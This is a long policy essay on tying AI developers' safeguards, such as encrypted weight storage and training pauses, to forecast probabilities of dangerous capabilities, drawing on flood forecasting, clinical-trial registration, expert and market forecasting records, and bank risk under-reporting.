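Flood forecasters can learn from a long record. A flood expected once in five years should occur about six times in thirty years on one river, and forecasters can also compare results across rivers. Central banks get new inflation figures every month. An AI developer can see many benchmark scores, but a model crosses a given dangerous threshold for the first time only once. The 1976 campaign is perhaps the closest match to the developer's situation, because officials had very few earlier pandemics to learn from.

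The flood forecasters also have less reason to mislead than an AI developer does. WFP used forecasts from a global flood-warning system and a Bangladeshi government centre, neither of which would have had to pay the households, and WFP itself wanted to pay them. An AI developer that runs its own pilots saves money and time whenever the forecast stays below the cutoff.

Central banks are more like AI developers, because they forecast the inflation they will have to act on. But private forecasters can check the bank's forecasts against the same public statistics, and investors lose money if they are wrong about inflation. This check can fail if outsiders just repeat what the bank tells them. RISMedia's *Fed Holds Rates Steady; Warsh Appoints Task Force in Five Policy Areas* (2026) reports that Warsh gave this as a reason for dropping the Fed's guidance. He said that when market prices only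 reflect the Fed's own statements, the Fed loses its most important source of information. Outside forecasts of a new AI model would have the same weakness if they relied on the developer's account of its pilot runs.

AI forecasts should be easier to check than inflation forecasts when the safeguards they trigger don't affect the capability being predicted. When a central bank raises rates because it expects inflation, and inflation stays low, the forecast may have been wrong or the policy may have worked. Encrypting a model's weights doesn't change what the model can do, so a later test can still show whether it reached the predicted capability. A pause in training can prevent the model from reaching that capability, and then a test can't show whether the forecast was right.

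## Writing the commitment down before training starts

An AI developer could write something like a Red Cross early action protocol for each large training run. It would need more detail than the Red Cross's, because the developer usually both makes the forecast and pays for the safeguards.

Other people have proposed parts of such a protocol. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments, suggested the basic form. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want developers to publish and defend the assumptions behind their forecasts. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called in November 2026 for developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on how much monitoring must improve before each threshold.

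Two non-exhaustive searches of research papers found no proposal that ties a safeguard to a stated forecast probability. Karnofsky's primer mentions a figure of 10 per cent, but this is the chance that a malicious actor succeeds in producing and releasing a weapon with the model's help. It helps define the dangerous ability but doesn't specify how likely that ability must be before a developer acts.

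### The event and the forecaster

The protocol has to begin by defining what would count as crossing the threshold. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that developers agree on a threshold while designing a test, so that experts can easily tell from the results whether a model has exceeded it. Its example threshold for cybersecurity is that a model can write malicious code and spread from inside a network with a high probability that standard security products will not notice. A forecaster would also need to know which networks and products the test uses, what probability counts as high, and the date by which the model would have to cross the threshold.

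The protocol should also specify how much effort testers will put into eliciting the capability. A model may fail after two days of their work and succeed after a month, so a developer that specifies only the threshold score can avoid reaching it by testing half-heartedly.

Perplexity would be easier to forecast. But according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at hacking while its perplexity stayed the same. Perplexity may be more useful for deciding when a developer must make a forecast than for defining the danger.

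The protocol also has to name the forecaster, preferably someone not responsible for finishing the training run on time. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends independent assessment when the consequences are severe, the assumptions are contested, or an institution's incentives threaten credible review. All three apply here. A reasonable arrangement is for an employee to make the forecast and an outsider with the same data to check it.

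### From pilot runs to a probability

Next, the protocol should fix the pilot runs, data and formulas that the forecaster may use. Barnett and Thiergart identify seven assumptions behind forecasts of future models. One is that evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable, including changes to compute, architecture, data quality and training setup. Another is that an easier ability will appear early enough before the dangerous one to serve as a warning. They think developers currently cannot rigorously justify this assumption, because nobody has a method for predicting whether there will be a gap between the two abilities or how large it will be.

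Barnett and Thiergart want outside experts to review the developer's justification for each assumption. They note that forecasters could earn trust through a good track record, but that none exists yet and there may be few model generations left in which to build one before a model is dangerous. Backtests can partly substitute for a track record.

Backtests also let the forecaster turn a predicted score into a probability. Suppose the pilots predict that a model will succeed on 35 per cent of tasks and the threshold is 50 per cent. The model will cross only if the prediction is at least 15 points too low. If this happened in one of 20 backtests, the obvious estimate is 5 per cent. With so few backtests, a more cautious choice is Laplace's rule of succession:

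$$P(\text{crossing}) \approx \frac{m+1}{n+2},$$

where $n$ is the number of backtests and $m$ is the number in which the prediction was too low by at least the required margin. The estimate is then 2/22, or about 9 per cent. Even with no such misses in 20 backtests, the rule gives 4.5 per cent, and the forecaster would need 98 backtests without a miss to get down to 1 per cent. If a safeguard is cheap enough to justify a cutoff of 1 per cent, a developer with 20 backtests should simply start it for every model.

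Each safeguard needs its own cutoff, because costs and lead times differ. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends similar staging for a government-led project, where staff would have to report a capability at a much lower level than the one that triggers a pause. These stages depend on capabilities a model has already shown, but a developer can stage its actions in the same way by the forecast probability of a capability.

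### Lodging, repeating and cancelling a forecast

The developer should file the forecast with a third party that records the date. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that high-risk organisations register their research plans with a verification authority. Registration would help prevent accidental violations and make it harder to pass off deliberate ones as accidents. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have companies notify the government of planned frontier runs, and later submit risk assessments or even obtain approval before training. A company could attach its forecast to the notification. If the forecast contains trade secrets, the company could publish only a hash, a short code computed from the file, which would reveal any later change.

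A forecast for a training run can go out of date before the run ends. The developer should repeat the forecast after a substantial increase in planned compute, a change in the training recipe, or a surprising result partway through. The protocol has to schedule tests of the model during training, because the developer won't find surprises without them.

Cancelling a safeguard should take stronger evidence than starting one, because the developer saves money by cancelling. A low score on the finished model, obtained with the agreed elicitation effort, is good evidence. A new forecast is weaker evidence, but it may be enough if it falls well below the cutoff and the outsider agrees. Without a gap between the levels for starting and cancelling, a forecast that moved between 9 and 11 per cent could repeatedly start and stop the same project.

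Competition may also tempt a developer to cancel its commitment. Karnofsky's primer accepts that an early voluntary commitment may let a company stop complying if a rival that has made no such commitment is close to building more capable models. OpenAI's framework allows a narrower exception, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival has released a similarly capable system without comparable protection. It must confirm that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. A forecast trigger could include the same conditions.

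### A sample clause for cyberattacks

The following clause is for an invented model. Its numbers are illustrative and do not reflect the scores of current models.

> Training runs from 1 July to 31 December. A crossing occurs if any version of the model produced in that period can take over at least 20 of the outside tester's 40 simulated company networks without setting off standard detection software. For the full test, the tester gets a version that does not refuse requests, five engineers, four weeks and ten attempts per network. The head of forecasting, who does not report to the head of training, and the tester each forecast the probability of a crossing from the same data, and the higher probability counts. Both use at least six pilot runs with the planned data and recipe, including post-training, and the largest pilot uses at least 3 per cent of the main run's compute. Both backtest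 the formula in the annex on at least 20 earlier results from hacking tests and use the rule of succession. The tester records both forecasts by 1 June. If either is missing or the tester considers the evidence unusable, the developer acts as though the probability were 40 per cent. At 5 per cent or more, the developer reserves staff and hardware for encrypted storage of the weights, and the tester runs one-week tests from 15 August, 1 October and 15 November. At 10 per cent or more, the storage must also work by 1 October. At 40 per cent or more, training must also stop at half the planned compute until the tester confirms that the storage works. Both repeat the forecast within two weeks if planned compute rises by more than a quarter, the recipe or data change, or a test result is more than 10 points above the forecast for that date. The storage requirement ends only if the finished model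 takes over fewer than 12 networks in the full test, or if a new forecast is below 5 per cent and the tester agrees. If any test shows a crossing, the developer stops training and takes the weights offline until the storage works.

Suppose the developer predicts from the pilots that the model will take over 14 of the 40 networks, and the forecast in one of the 20 backtests was too low by at least the 15 points needed for a crossing. The probability of a crossing is then 9 per cent, just below the cutoff for building the storage. The developer reserves staff and hardware and pays for the three tests. The finished model takes over 15 networks, so there is no crossing, and the developer has avoided the cost of building the storage.

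Now suppose the pilots predict 17 networks. A crossing requires the forecast to be too low by at least 7.5 points, as it was in five of the 20 backtests, so the probability of a crossing is 27 per cent. The developer has the storage working by 1 October, but the finished model takes over only 16 networks, so the alarm was false. If the forecasts are calibrated, almost three-quarters of alarms at this probability should be false. The developer must still keep the storage because 16 is above the limit of 12.

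In the worst case, the forecast is again 9 per cent, but the test that starts on 15 November shows the model taking over 22 networks. The developer stops training and takes the weights offline on 22 November, when the test ends. If the model crossed just after the previous test began, dangerous weights could have been exposed to theft on ordinary servers for up to 52 days. Building the storage normally takes four months, but if the reserved staff and hardware halve that, training can resume in late January instead of late March. If the forecast had been above 10 per cent, the storage would have been ready on 1 October, before the crossing. Even with a perfectly calibrated method, a crossing will follow about one in eleven forecasts of 9 per cent.

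### When nobody can make a usable forecast

The sample clause assumes that the pilots can take over some networks. If every pilot fails, or the training recipe is so new that backtests on earlier models are of little use, the developer may have no usable forecast. The developer can then treat the threshold as crossed, test more often, or limit the increase in compute.

Treating the threshold as crossed is the most cautious of these. METR's template requires this when a developer cannot rule out a capability, and OpenAI did much the same when it judged that Astra might have Critical cyber capability. Barnett and Thiergart go further, suggesting that regulation could halt development if a developer cannot adequately justify its assumptions.

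The drawback is that a developer may never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely, as Karnofsky acknowledges. If the rule requires certainty, every model will need every safeguard. METR's template calls only for "reasonably strong evidence" and doesn't define the phrase.

Testing more often is less of a burden, but it only helps the developer notice sooner that a model has crossed a threshold. If a safeguard takes 17 weeks to build and work starts only after a test detects the capability, testing every six weeks could leave the model without the safeguard for up to 23 weeks after it gains the capability. Weekly tests would reduce this to 18 weeks, not counting the time the tests take. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a framework that stops development only after a model has passed the Critical threshold, and asks for a credible plan to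 pause earlier. More frequent tests alone would not address that criticism.

Limiting the increase in compute makes forecasting easier, because the developer has to predict performance over a smaller increase. Suppose a developer wants to increase compute sixteenfold, and each review takes four weeks. If it reviews the model after every doubling, it pauses three times on the way, for twelve weeks in total. If it reviews after every quadrupling, it pauses once, for four weeks. OpenAI did something similar after the Hugging Face break-in. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it conducted smaller-scale training and evaluations. Like the compute limits in law, a limit on compute increases doesn't account for better training recipes.

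The choice should depend mainly on the safeguard. More frequent tests may be enough for a misuse filter, since the developer can delay release. For weight security, the developer should instead treat the threshold as crossed or keep each increase in compute small. The sample clause combines these approaches by requiring secure storage before training passes the halfway point.

### Registered promises in medicine

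Medical researchers register the outcomes they will measure before a clinical trial begins, so that they cannot later report only the favorable ones. Several countries require registration by law. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked how well this works by comparing 67 trials with their registered plans or protocols. These were all the trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015.

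They found discrepancies that needed correcting in 58 of the trials (87 per cent), though some were fairly minor. Only 13 trials (19 per cent) failed to report a registered primary outcome, the kind that matters most in judging whether a treatment works. But only 55 per cent of the registered secondary outcomes appeared in the reports, and researchers had added 365 new outcomes without saying they were new.

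All five journals were listed as endorsing reporting guidelines that forbid this. Goldacre and colleagues sent a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received. The study did not compare registered with unregistered trials, so it does not show that registration is useless. Registration made the changes detectable, but it did not stop researchers from making them or ensure that journals corrected them.

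An AI developer could make similar changes by reporting a different hacking test or giving the testers less time than it promised. Some changes will have good reasons, such as a fault in the original test. The medical guidelines allow changes if researchers disclose and explain them, as Goldacre and colleagues did when they added two outcomes to their own study. A developer's protocol could allow changes on the same conditions.

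The protocol also needs someone responsible for comparing the registered forecast with what the developer later did, and able to act on a discrepancy. For example, the protocol could forbid release until the tester has published that comparison. Goldacre and colleagues took one to seven hours to assess each trial, so checking a company that trains only a few frontier models a year should take little time. METR's template adds a yearly outside audit and a way for employees to report violations anonymously.

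### Whether exact cutoffs are too precise

A cutoff of 10 per cent may suggest that forecasters know more than they do. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most estimates of frontier AI risk are qualitative and that the numerical ones often come from expert consultation rather than historical data. In the sample clause, one more miss in the 20 backtests would have been weak evidence about the model, but it would have raised the probability from 9 to 14 per cent and required the developer to build the storage.

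A policy can set an exact probability as its cutoff even when the forecast is uncertain, because the cutoff is a decision about how much risk to accept. The forecast can be given as a range to show its uncertainty. Vaguer wording in the policy wouldn't improve the evidence, and if the policy requires action when a model is "likely" to cross a capability threshold, staff can wait until the forecast is 60 per cent and still claim to have followed it.

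The protocol then has to specify which part of the range the developer will act on. With one miss in 20 backtests, the usual 95 per cent upper limit on the miss rate is about 22 per cent, so a developer that acted on the upper limit would build the storage. Even with no misses, it would need 29 backtests to bring the limit below 10 per cent, and until then it would have to build the storage for every model. That is expensive for a safeguard that few models need, but it may be reasonable for weight security, which the developer will probably need for a later model anyway.

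## Forecasts from people outside the company

Under the sample clause, an outside tester makes a second forecast from the developer's own data. A developer could go further and take the probability from a panel of experts, people with a record of accurate predictions, or a prediction market. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the event's probability. These outsiders usually save nothing when a forecast is low. Google DeepMind once used trained forecasters to predict risks from one of its models, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

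### How a panel arrives at a probability

Organisers often recruit both domain experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters are generalists who have done exceptionally well at predicting events, for instance by finishing in the top 2 per cent of a US government forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for its 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Fifty-nine per cent of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

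Questions for forecasters are harder to word than they might seem. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey it ran with the institute, asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to speed up threefold before 2029. The organisers defined this as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period as it had from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Even so, some participants seem to have interpreted the question differently from others. Forecasters would probably also disagree about the meaning of Anthropic's threshold for a doubled rate of progress.

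A panel can also have several rounds, with people reading each other's reasons before answering again. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, partly to see whether people who disagreed could persuade each other. In the first stage, around July, the superforecasters gave about a 5 per cent chance that AI would score above 55 per cent by 2024 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. That summer a system called Minerva raised the record from 7 to 50 per cent. By the final stage, around October, the superforecasters had raised their forecasts considerably, as Steinhardt (2023) recounts in *AI forecasting two years in*.

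The organisers then pool the answers, and their choice of method can determine whether a safeguard starts. Suppose five panellists give 2, 5, 8, 10 and 60 per cent. The median is 8 per cent and the average is 17. If the two people with the best records gave 5 and 10 and count three times as much as the others, the weighted average is 13. With a cutoff of 10 per cent, the developer would act on either average but not on the median. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecasts were much more accurate than those of a typical participant. But the median doesn't reflect how high the 60 per cent forecast is, and that panellist may know something the others don't. The developer should therefore choose the pooling method before it sees any answers.

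Some of the most useful questions are conditional, asking how likely one event is if another happens. In the biosecurity study, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The increase amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, and a figure of this kind can be used for $L$ in the cost-loss rule. The panel's median estimate was 1.25 per cent if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, but 0.4 per cent if companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders. By these estimates, the two measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. This gives a rough value for $e$, though a developer controls only the jailbreak protection.

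These numbers are uncertain. When the institute asked 77 people a similar question about epidemic risk later in 2025, the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a factor of 200.

Conditional forecasts can also show which test results are worth waiting for. In the METR pilot, the experts' median chance of a threefold speed-up was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent. When they assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5 and 18 per cent, which removed most of the gap. Assuming that AI had beaten people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long machine-learning tasks, would have changed the forecasts little, because many participants already expected it. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the pilot had only 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

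### The record on benchmarks

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. Each question had a prize pool of 5,000 dollars. The best score on MATH was then 6.9 per cent, and the forecasters expected it to reach 12.7 per cent by June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt 2022) reports that it reached 50.3 per cent. On MMLU, the forecasters expected 57.1 per cent and the result was about 68 per cent. Both results were in the far tails of the forecast distributions.

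The MATH result came out on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have looked slightly too high. So the forecasters had a reasonable idea of the trend but barely allowed for a large jump by one team, which is what a developer planning safeguards has to worry about. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, but this explains only part of the error. Steinhardt separately paid the forecasting group Samotsvety around 2,500 dollars for a forecast without that limit, and the group still gave only about a 25 per cent chance of exceeding 50.3 per cent by 2026.

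Forecasters in the 2022 tournament did poorly on AI too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to four results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
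| Gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A forecast trigger with a 10 per cent cutoff would have fired for three of the four if it used the experts' forecasts, but for only one if it used the superforecasters' forecasts.

The biosecurity study looked at an ability closer to a dangerous one. Fifty-seven virologists helped write its troubleshooting test, the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory work. Most participants thought AI would not match the top team before 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already matched it. A developer that timed its safeguards by the median forecast would have been about five years late.

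In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger panel to forecast the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year, at a success rate of 80 per cent instead of METR's usual 50. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. On a logarithmic scale, that was almost nine-tenths of the growth the experts expected by December. METR had tested the model in March, so much of the growth the panel was asked to forecast had already happened when the survey opened.

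The same experts' median date for an 8-hour horizon was 2030. If the 80% horizon doubled every 196 days, the slowest of METR's rates for the 50% horizon, it would reach 8 hours in early 2027. Progress may slow as the experts expect, but a developer using their forecast would be relying on that slowdown.

Forecasters did better at predicting 2025 AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, most recruited through social media or an AI newsletter.

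| Benchmark | Record at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

Half of these respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were unusually ready to predict fast progress. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) notes that OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. o3 raised the FrontierMath record to 24 per cent, which made the FrontierMath question much easier for anyone who answered late. The forecasts were furthest off on the hacking benchmark, the one in the table most directly related to a dangerous capability.

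The survey included a question about a real safeguard threshold. The median respondent gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from Medium to High during 2025, and OpenAI did. Most respondents put the chance below 50 per cent, but the median forecast would still have set off a trigger with a cutoff of 10 or 20 per cent.

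### Correcting for past errors

If panels tend to be late, a developer could raise their probabilities, for example by multiplying the odds by three. This would raise the superforecasters' average for the four results in the 2022 tournament from 9.7 to 24 per cent, about the same as the experts' average. Multiplying the odds by three has the same effect on the decision as lowering the cutoff from 10 to 3.6 per cent. At that cutoff, the superforecasters' forecasts would have set off the trigger for three of the four results.

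All four results are events that happened, so they can't show how many false alarms the lower cutoff would have caused. Forecasters also learn from earlier errors. At least one participant in the 2022 tournament cited Steinhardt's first results as a warning not to underestimate progress, and if forecasters have already corrected for this, a developer that lowers the cutoff to correct for it again will overshoot. A lower cutoff also helps only if the panel's probability for the event reaches it. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part in the Hypermind contest, thought the MATH result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even with software that let him enter a wider distribution. A trigger set at 50 per cent on MATH would not have fired on his forecast even with a 5 per cent cutoff.

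More seriously, panels sometimes expect too much. In 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the results with predictions from 77 people.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
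|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only about four people in the group with language models finished all three tasks, so the true rate is uncertain, but it was very probably well below 27 per cent. In biology, panels expected a model to reach a given test score years later than one did, but greatly overestimated how much models would help beginners in a laboratory. Adjusting the laboratory forecast to correct for the error on the test score would have made it worse. Forecasters also expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified, on image recognition under deliberate interference (one of Steinhardt's four benchmarks) and, outside AI, on the cost of clean hydrogen. A developer would need a separate correction for each kind of question, and there is only this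 one trial on which to base a correction for help given to beginners.

### Access, speed and money

Outsiders rarely see pilot runs, and those who do may not be free to use what they know. A participant in both the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament commented under Steinhardt's 2023 post that they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result months before it was public. A panel that sets a trigger would need access to such information under a confidentiality agreement, which would make the panel smaller and harder to recruit.

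Panels are also slow. The spring 2026 survey took three weeks, during which the record doubled. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than 10,000 dollars and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). A small panel could therefore just about meet the sample clause's two-week deadline for new forecasts.

A prediction market updates continuously, but few people trade on narrow technical questions. On Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, a small market that uses play money, traders at one point gave a 14 per cent chance to a horizon above 40 hours. One determined trader could probably push such a price below a 10 per cent cutoff. The market also resolves according to what METR publishes, and METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the price partly reflects traders'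 expectations about whether METR will build longer tests. Similarly, some respondents to the 2025 survey gave low forecasts for Cybench because they thought companies would avoid reporting high scores. A forecasting question used as a trigger should refer to an independent test that will take place regardless of what the developer wants.

If the developer pays the forecasters, it can decline to rehire those whose warnings cost it money. Several developers could instead pay into a common fund that appoints forecasters for fixed terms. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already support some outside forecasting by donating towards the model and search costs of people who enter AI forecasters in tournaments run by Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform.

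A market's forecast can also become unreliable if traders expect the developer to act on it. Suppose a price above 10 per cent makes the developer pause training, and the pause prevents the model from crossing the threshold. Traders who think the model would cross without a pause lose money if they push the price above 10 per cent, so the price may stay just below that. To avoid this, the contract would have to cover only whether the model crosses the threshold if training continues as planned, and everyone would have to be refunded if training doesn't.

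Conditional forecasts also don't isolate cause and effect, a weakness discussed in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). A panel might say that a model is more likely to be stolen if its developer has installed the strongest security, only because developers install it for models that spies want. Anyone using a panel to estimate $e$ should ask about the same model with and without the safeguard.

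### AI forecasters

Language models that research a question and return a probability have improved quickly. In early 2026, Metaculus compared a team of the best bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The professionals won by 1.25 points on its scale, down from 20 in mid-2025 and too little to rule out luck. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. In September, a bot won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. That summer, Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of this at 15 per cent.

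The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) makes a similar claim about its own benchmark. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. On the benchmark's market questions, forecasters receive the current market price. Dominus's *The copier line* (2026) reports that none of 527 forecasters reliably did better than that price, and neither did the superforecasters' median. A bot may still improve on market prices when combined with them, since *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that combining its system's forecasts with market prices worked better than using the prices alone.

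The main advantage of bots for a forecast trigger is speed. One company's bot produces a forecast in about ten minutes for a few dollars, so an auditor could repeat the forecast after every change to the training plan. One man in Texas built the cup's winning bot in less than 150 hours of work. A bot could also examine confidential pilot runs on the developer's own computers, so no panellists would have to promise secrecy. Its operator can test it on past questions using only information available at the time, although the answers may have been in the language model's training data.

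The tournaments provide little evidence about the forecasts that safeguards need. The cup covers four months, so its results are much more useful for planning a filter for the next model than for planning a data centre that takes three years to build. In a test by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year before the September cup, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the bot companies, describes the tournament wins as closer to exhibition results and notes that bots are sometimes overconfident. A developer that used its own model to forecast the model's successor would also have a conflict of interest, so the auditor should choose the bot.

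### Forecasting, auditing or holding a veto

When a curve from pilot runs has passed its backtests, outsiders probably help more by auditing it than by replacing it with their own forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, neither individual forecasters nor their pooled medians beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. An auditor can check that the pilots used the planned training data, that the developer reported all of them, and that the backtests include the failures. Auditing takes less time than assembling a panel, but an auditor who starts from the developer's number may stay too close to it.

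A separate outside forecast is more useful when the pilots all fail or the recipe is new. Given the record on benchmarks, a developer should let such a forecast raise the probability but never lower it. The sample clause similarly uses the higher of two forecasts. Suppose each forecaster misses 30 per cent of crossings and raises a false alarm for 20 per cent of harmless models. If their errors are independent, both miss 9 per cent of crossings, but at least one raises a false alarm for 36 per cent of harmless models. Forecasters who share the same pilot runs will make many of the same mistakes, so using the higher forecast will prevent fewer misses and add fewer false alarms.

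METR's template gives outsiders the most power, because an outside organisation has to approve each increase in scale. This protects against a developer that ignores a high forecast. But the organisation will be blamed for a disaster and loses nothing from a delay, so it may refuse too often. If it depends on the developer's fees, it may refuse too rarely. Limiting the veto to decisions to cancel a safeguard that has already started avoids some of these problems. The organisation can usually base that decision on tests of the finished model, and work on the safeguard continues while it decides.

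## How a developer could pick a forecast that delays safeguards, and what limits this

Every capability forecast depends on choices of method, and those choices can move the start of work on a safeguard by almost a year. A developer that wants to put off spending on the safeguard can pick the method that gives the latest date and describe that method accurately. Even an outsider with a veto may struggle to object, because no statement in the forecast is false.

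### Seven choices that move the date

| Choice | Version that delays the safeguard | True statement in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Count only tasks that the model completes 80 per cent of the time, not 50 | Attackers prefer reliable tools |
| Pilot runs | Leave out a pilot that did unusually well | Its recipe differed slightly from the planned one |
| Curve shape | Use a curve with a ceiling | Scores on many benchmarks have levelled off |
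| Fitting window | Start the trend in 2019 | A longer record includes more models |
| Elicitation | Assume simple tools | Most users have nothing better |
| Interval width | Count only the scatter around the fitted curve | The calculation follows a textbook method |
| Date of issue | Publish just before new pilot results arrive | The forecast used all the evidence available that day |

Some of these choices change the forecast a lot. Pimpale and colleagues' two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified differ by 33 points only because they assume different elicitation.

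A narrow interval makes a forecast look more precise, but it also delays any trigger with a cutoff below 50 per cent. Suppose a safeguard must start when the probability of a crossing reaches 10 per cent. The central forecast puts the crossing 21 months away, and the errors follow a bell curve. If their standard deviation is six months, the safeguard must start after about 13 months. If the developer claims a standard deviation of three months, it can wait until about 17 months.

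### Three start dates from one table

Suppose a developer's best model has a time horizon of 16 hours. The developer has promised to have a safeguard working by the time a model reaches 160 hours, which is four working weeks, and the safeguard takes 12 months to build. Getting from 16 to 160 hours takes $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ doublings. In January 2026, METR published three doubling times in a single table, and each gives a different date for starting work on the safeguard.

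| Releases included | Doubling time | Forecast crossing | When to start work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | In about 10 months | 2 months ago |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | In about 14 months | In 2 months |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | In about 21 months | In 9 months |

A developer that wants to wait can choose the last row and truthfully say that it covers the longest period. It can also find a respectable argument for slower growth. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported METR's first suggestion of a speed-up in 2024. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable part of compute spending.

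The choice of test tasks also affects the forecast. On METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131, which would put the crossing almost four months later.

A vague threshold gives the developer even more room to delay safeguards. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more for a 50 per cent success rate, but at about 3 hours for 80 per cent. If the developer promises safeguards at 160 hours without specifying a success rate, it can count from 3 hours, which adds more than two doublings. Assuming that both horizons double equally fast, the crossing is then about two years away at the middle rate. Counting from 3 hours and choosing the slowest rate together move the forecast crossing from 10 months away to about three years away.

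The whole example also lies above 16 hours, where METR considers its measurements unreliable, so nobody could show by testing that the developer had chosen the wrong row. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it expects to take eight hours or more, and estimated the lengths of the rest.

### Banks, budgets and construction projects

Regulators make banks hold equity capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The amount required for a bank's trading depends on value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that the bank's own model predicts it will exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A lower VaR means the bank has to hold less capital. The bank is therefore in much the same position as a developer whose own forecast determines when it must pay for a safeguard.

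*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counted the days when losses exceeded VaR, called exceptions, at 16 large commercial banks between 2002 and 2013. An accurate model should produce the same number of exceptions however much capital the bank has. But a bank whose equity fell by one standard deviation had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, compared with an average of 0.54 per quarter.

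An innocent explanation is that the models happened to fail when capital was low, as in the financial crisis. To test this, Begley and colleagues used a rule under which regulators scrutinise a bank more closely once it has five exceptions in a year. Banks just past that threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just short of it. Model quality is unlikely to change sharply at the threshold, but a bank that already faces extra scrutiny has less to lose by under-reporting risk.

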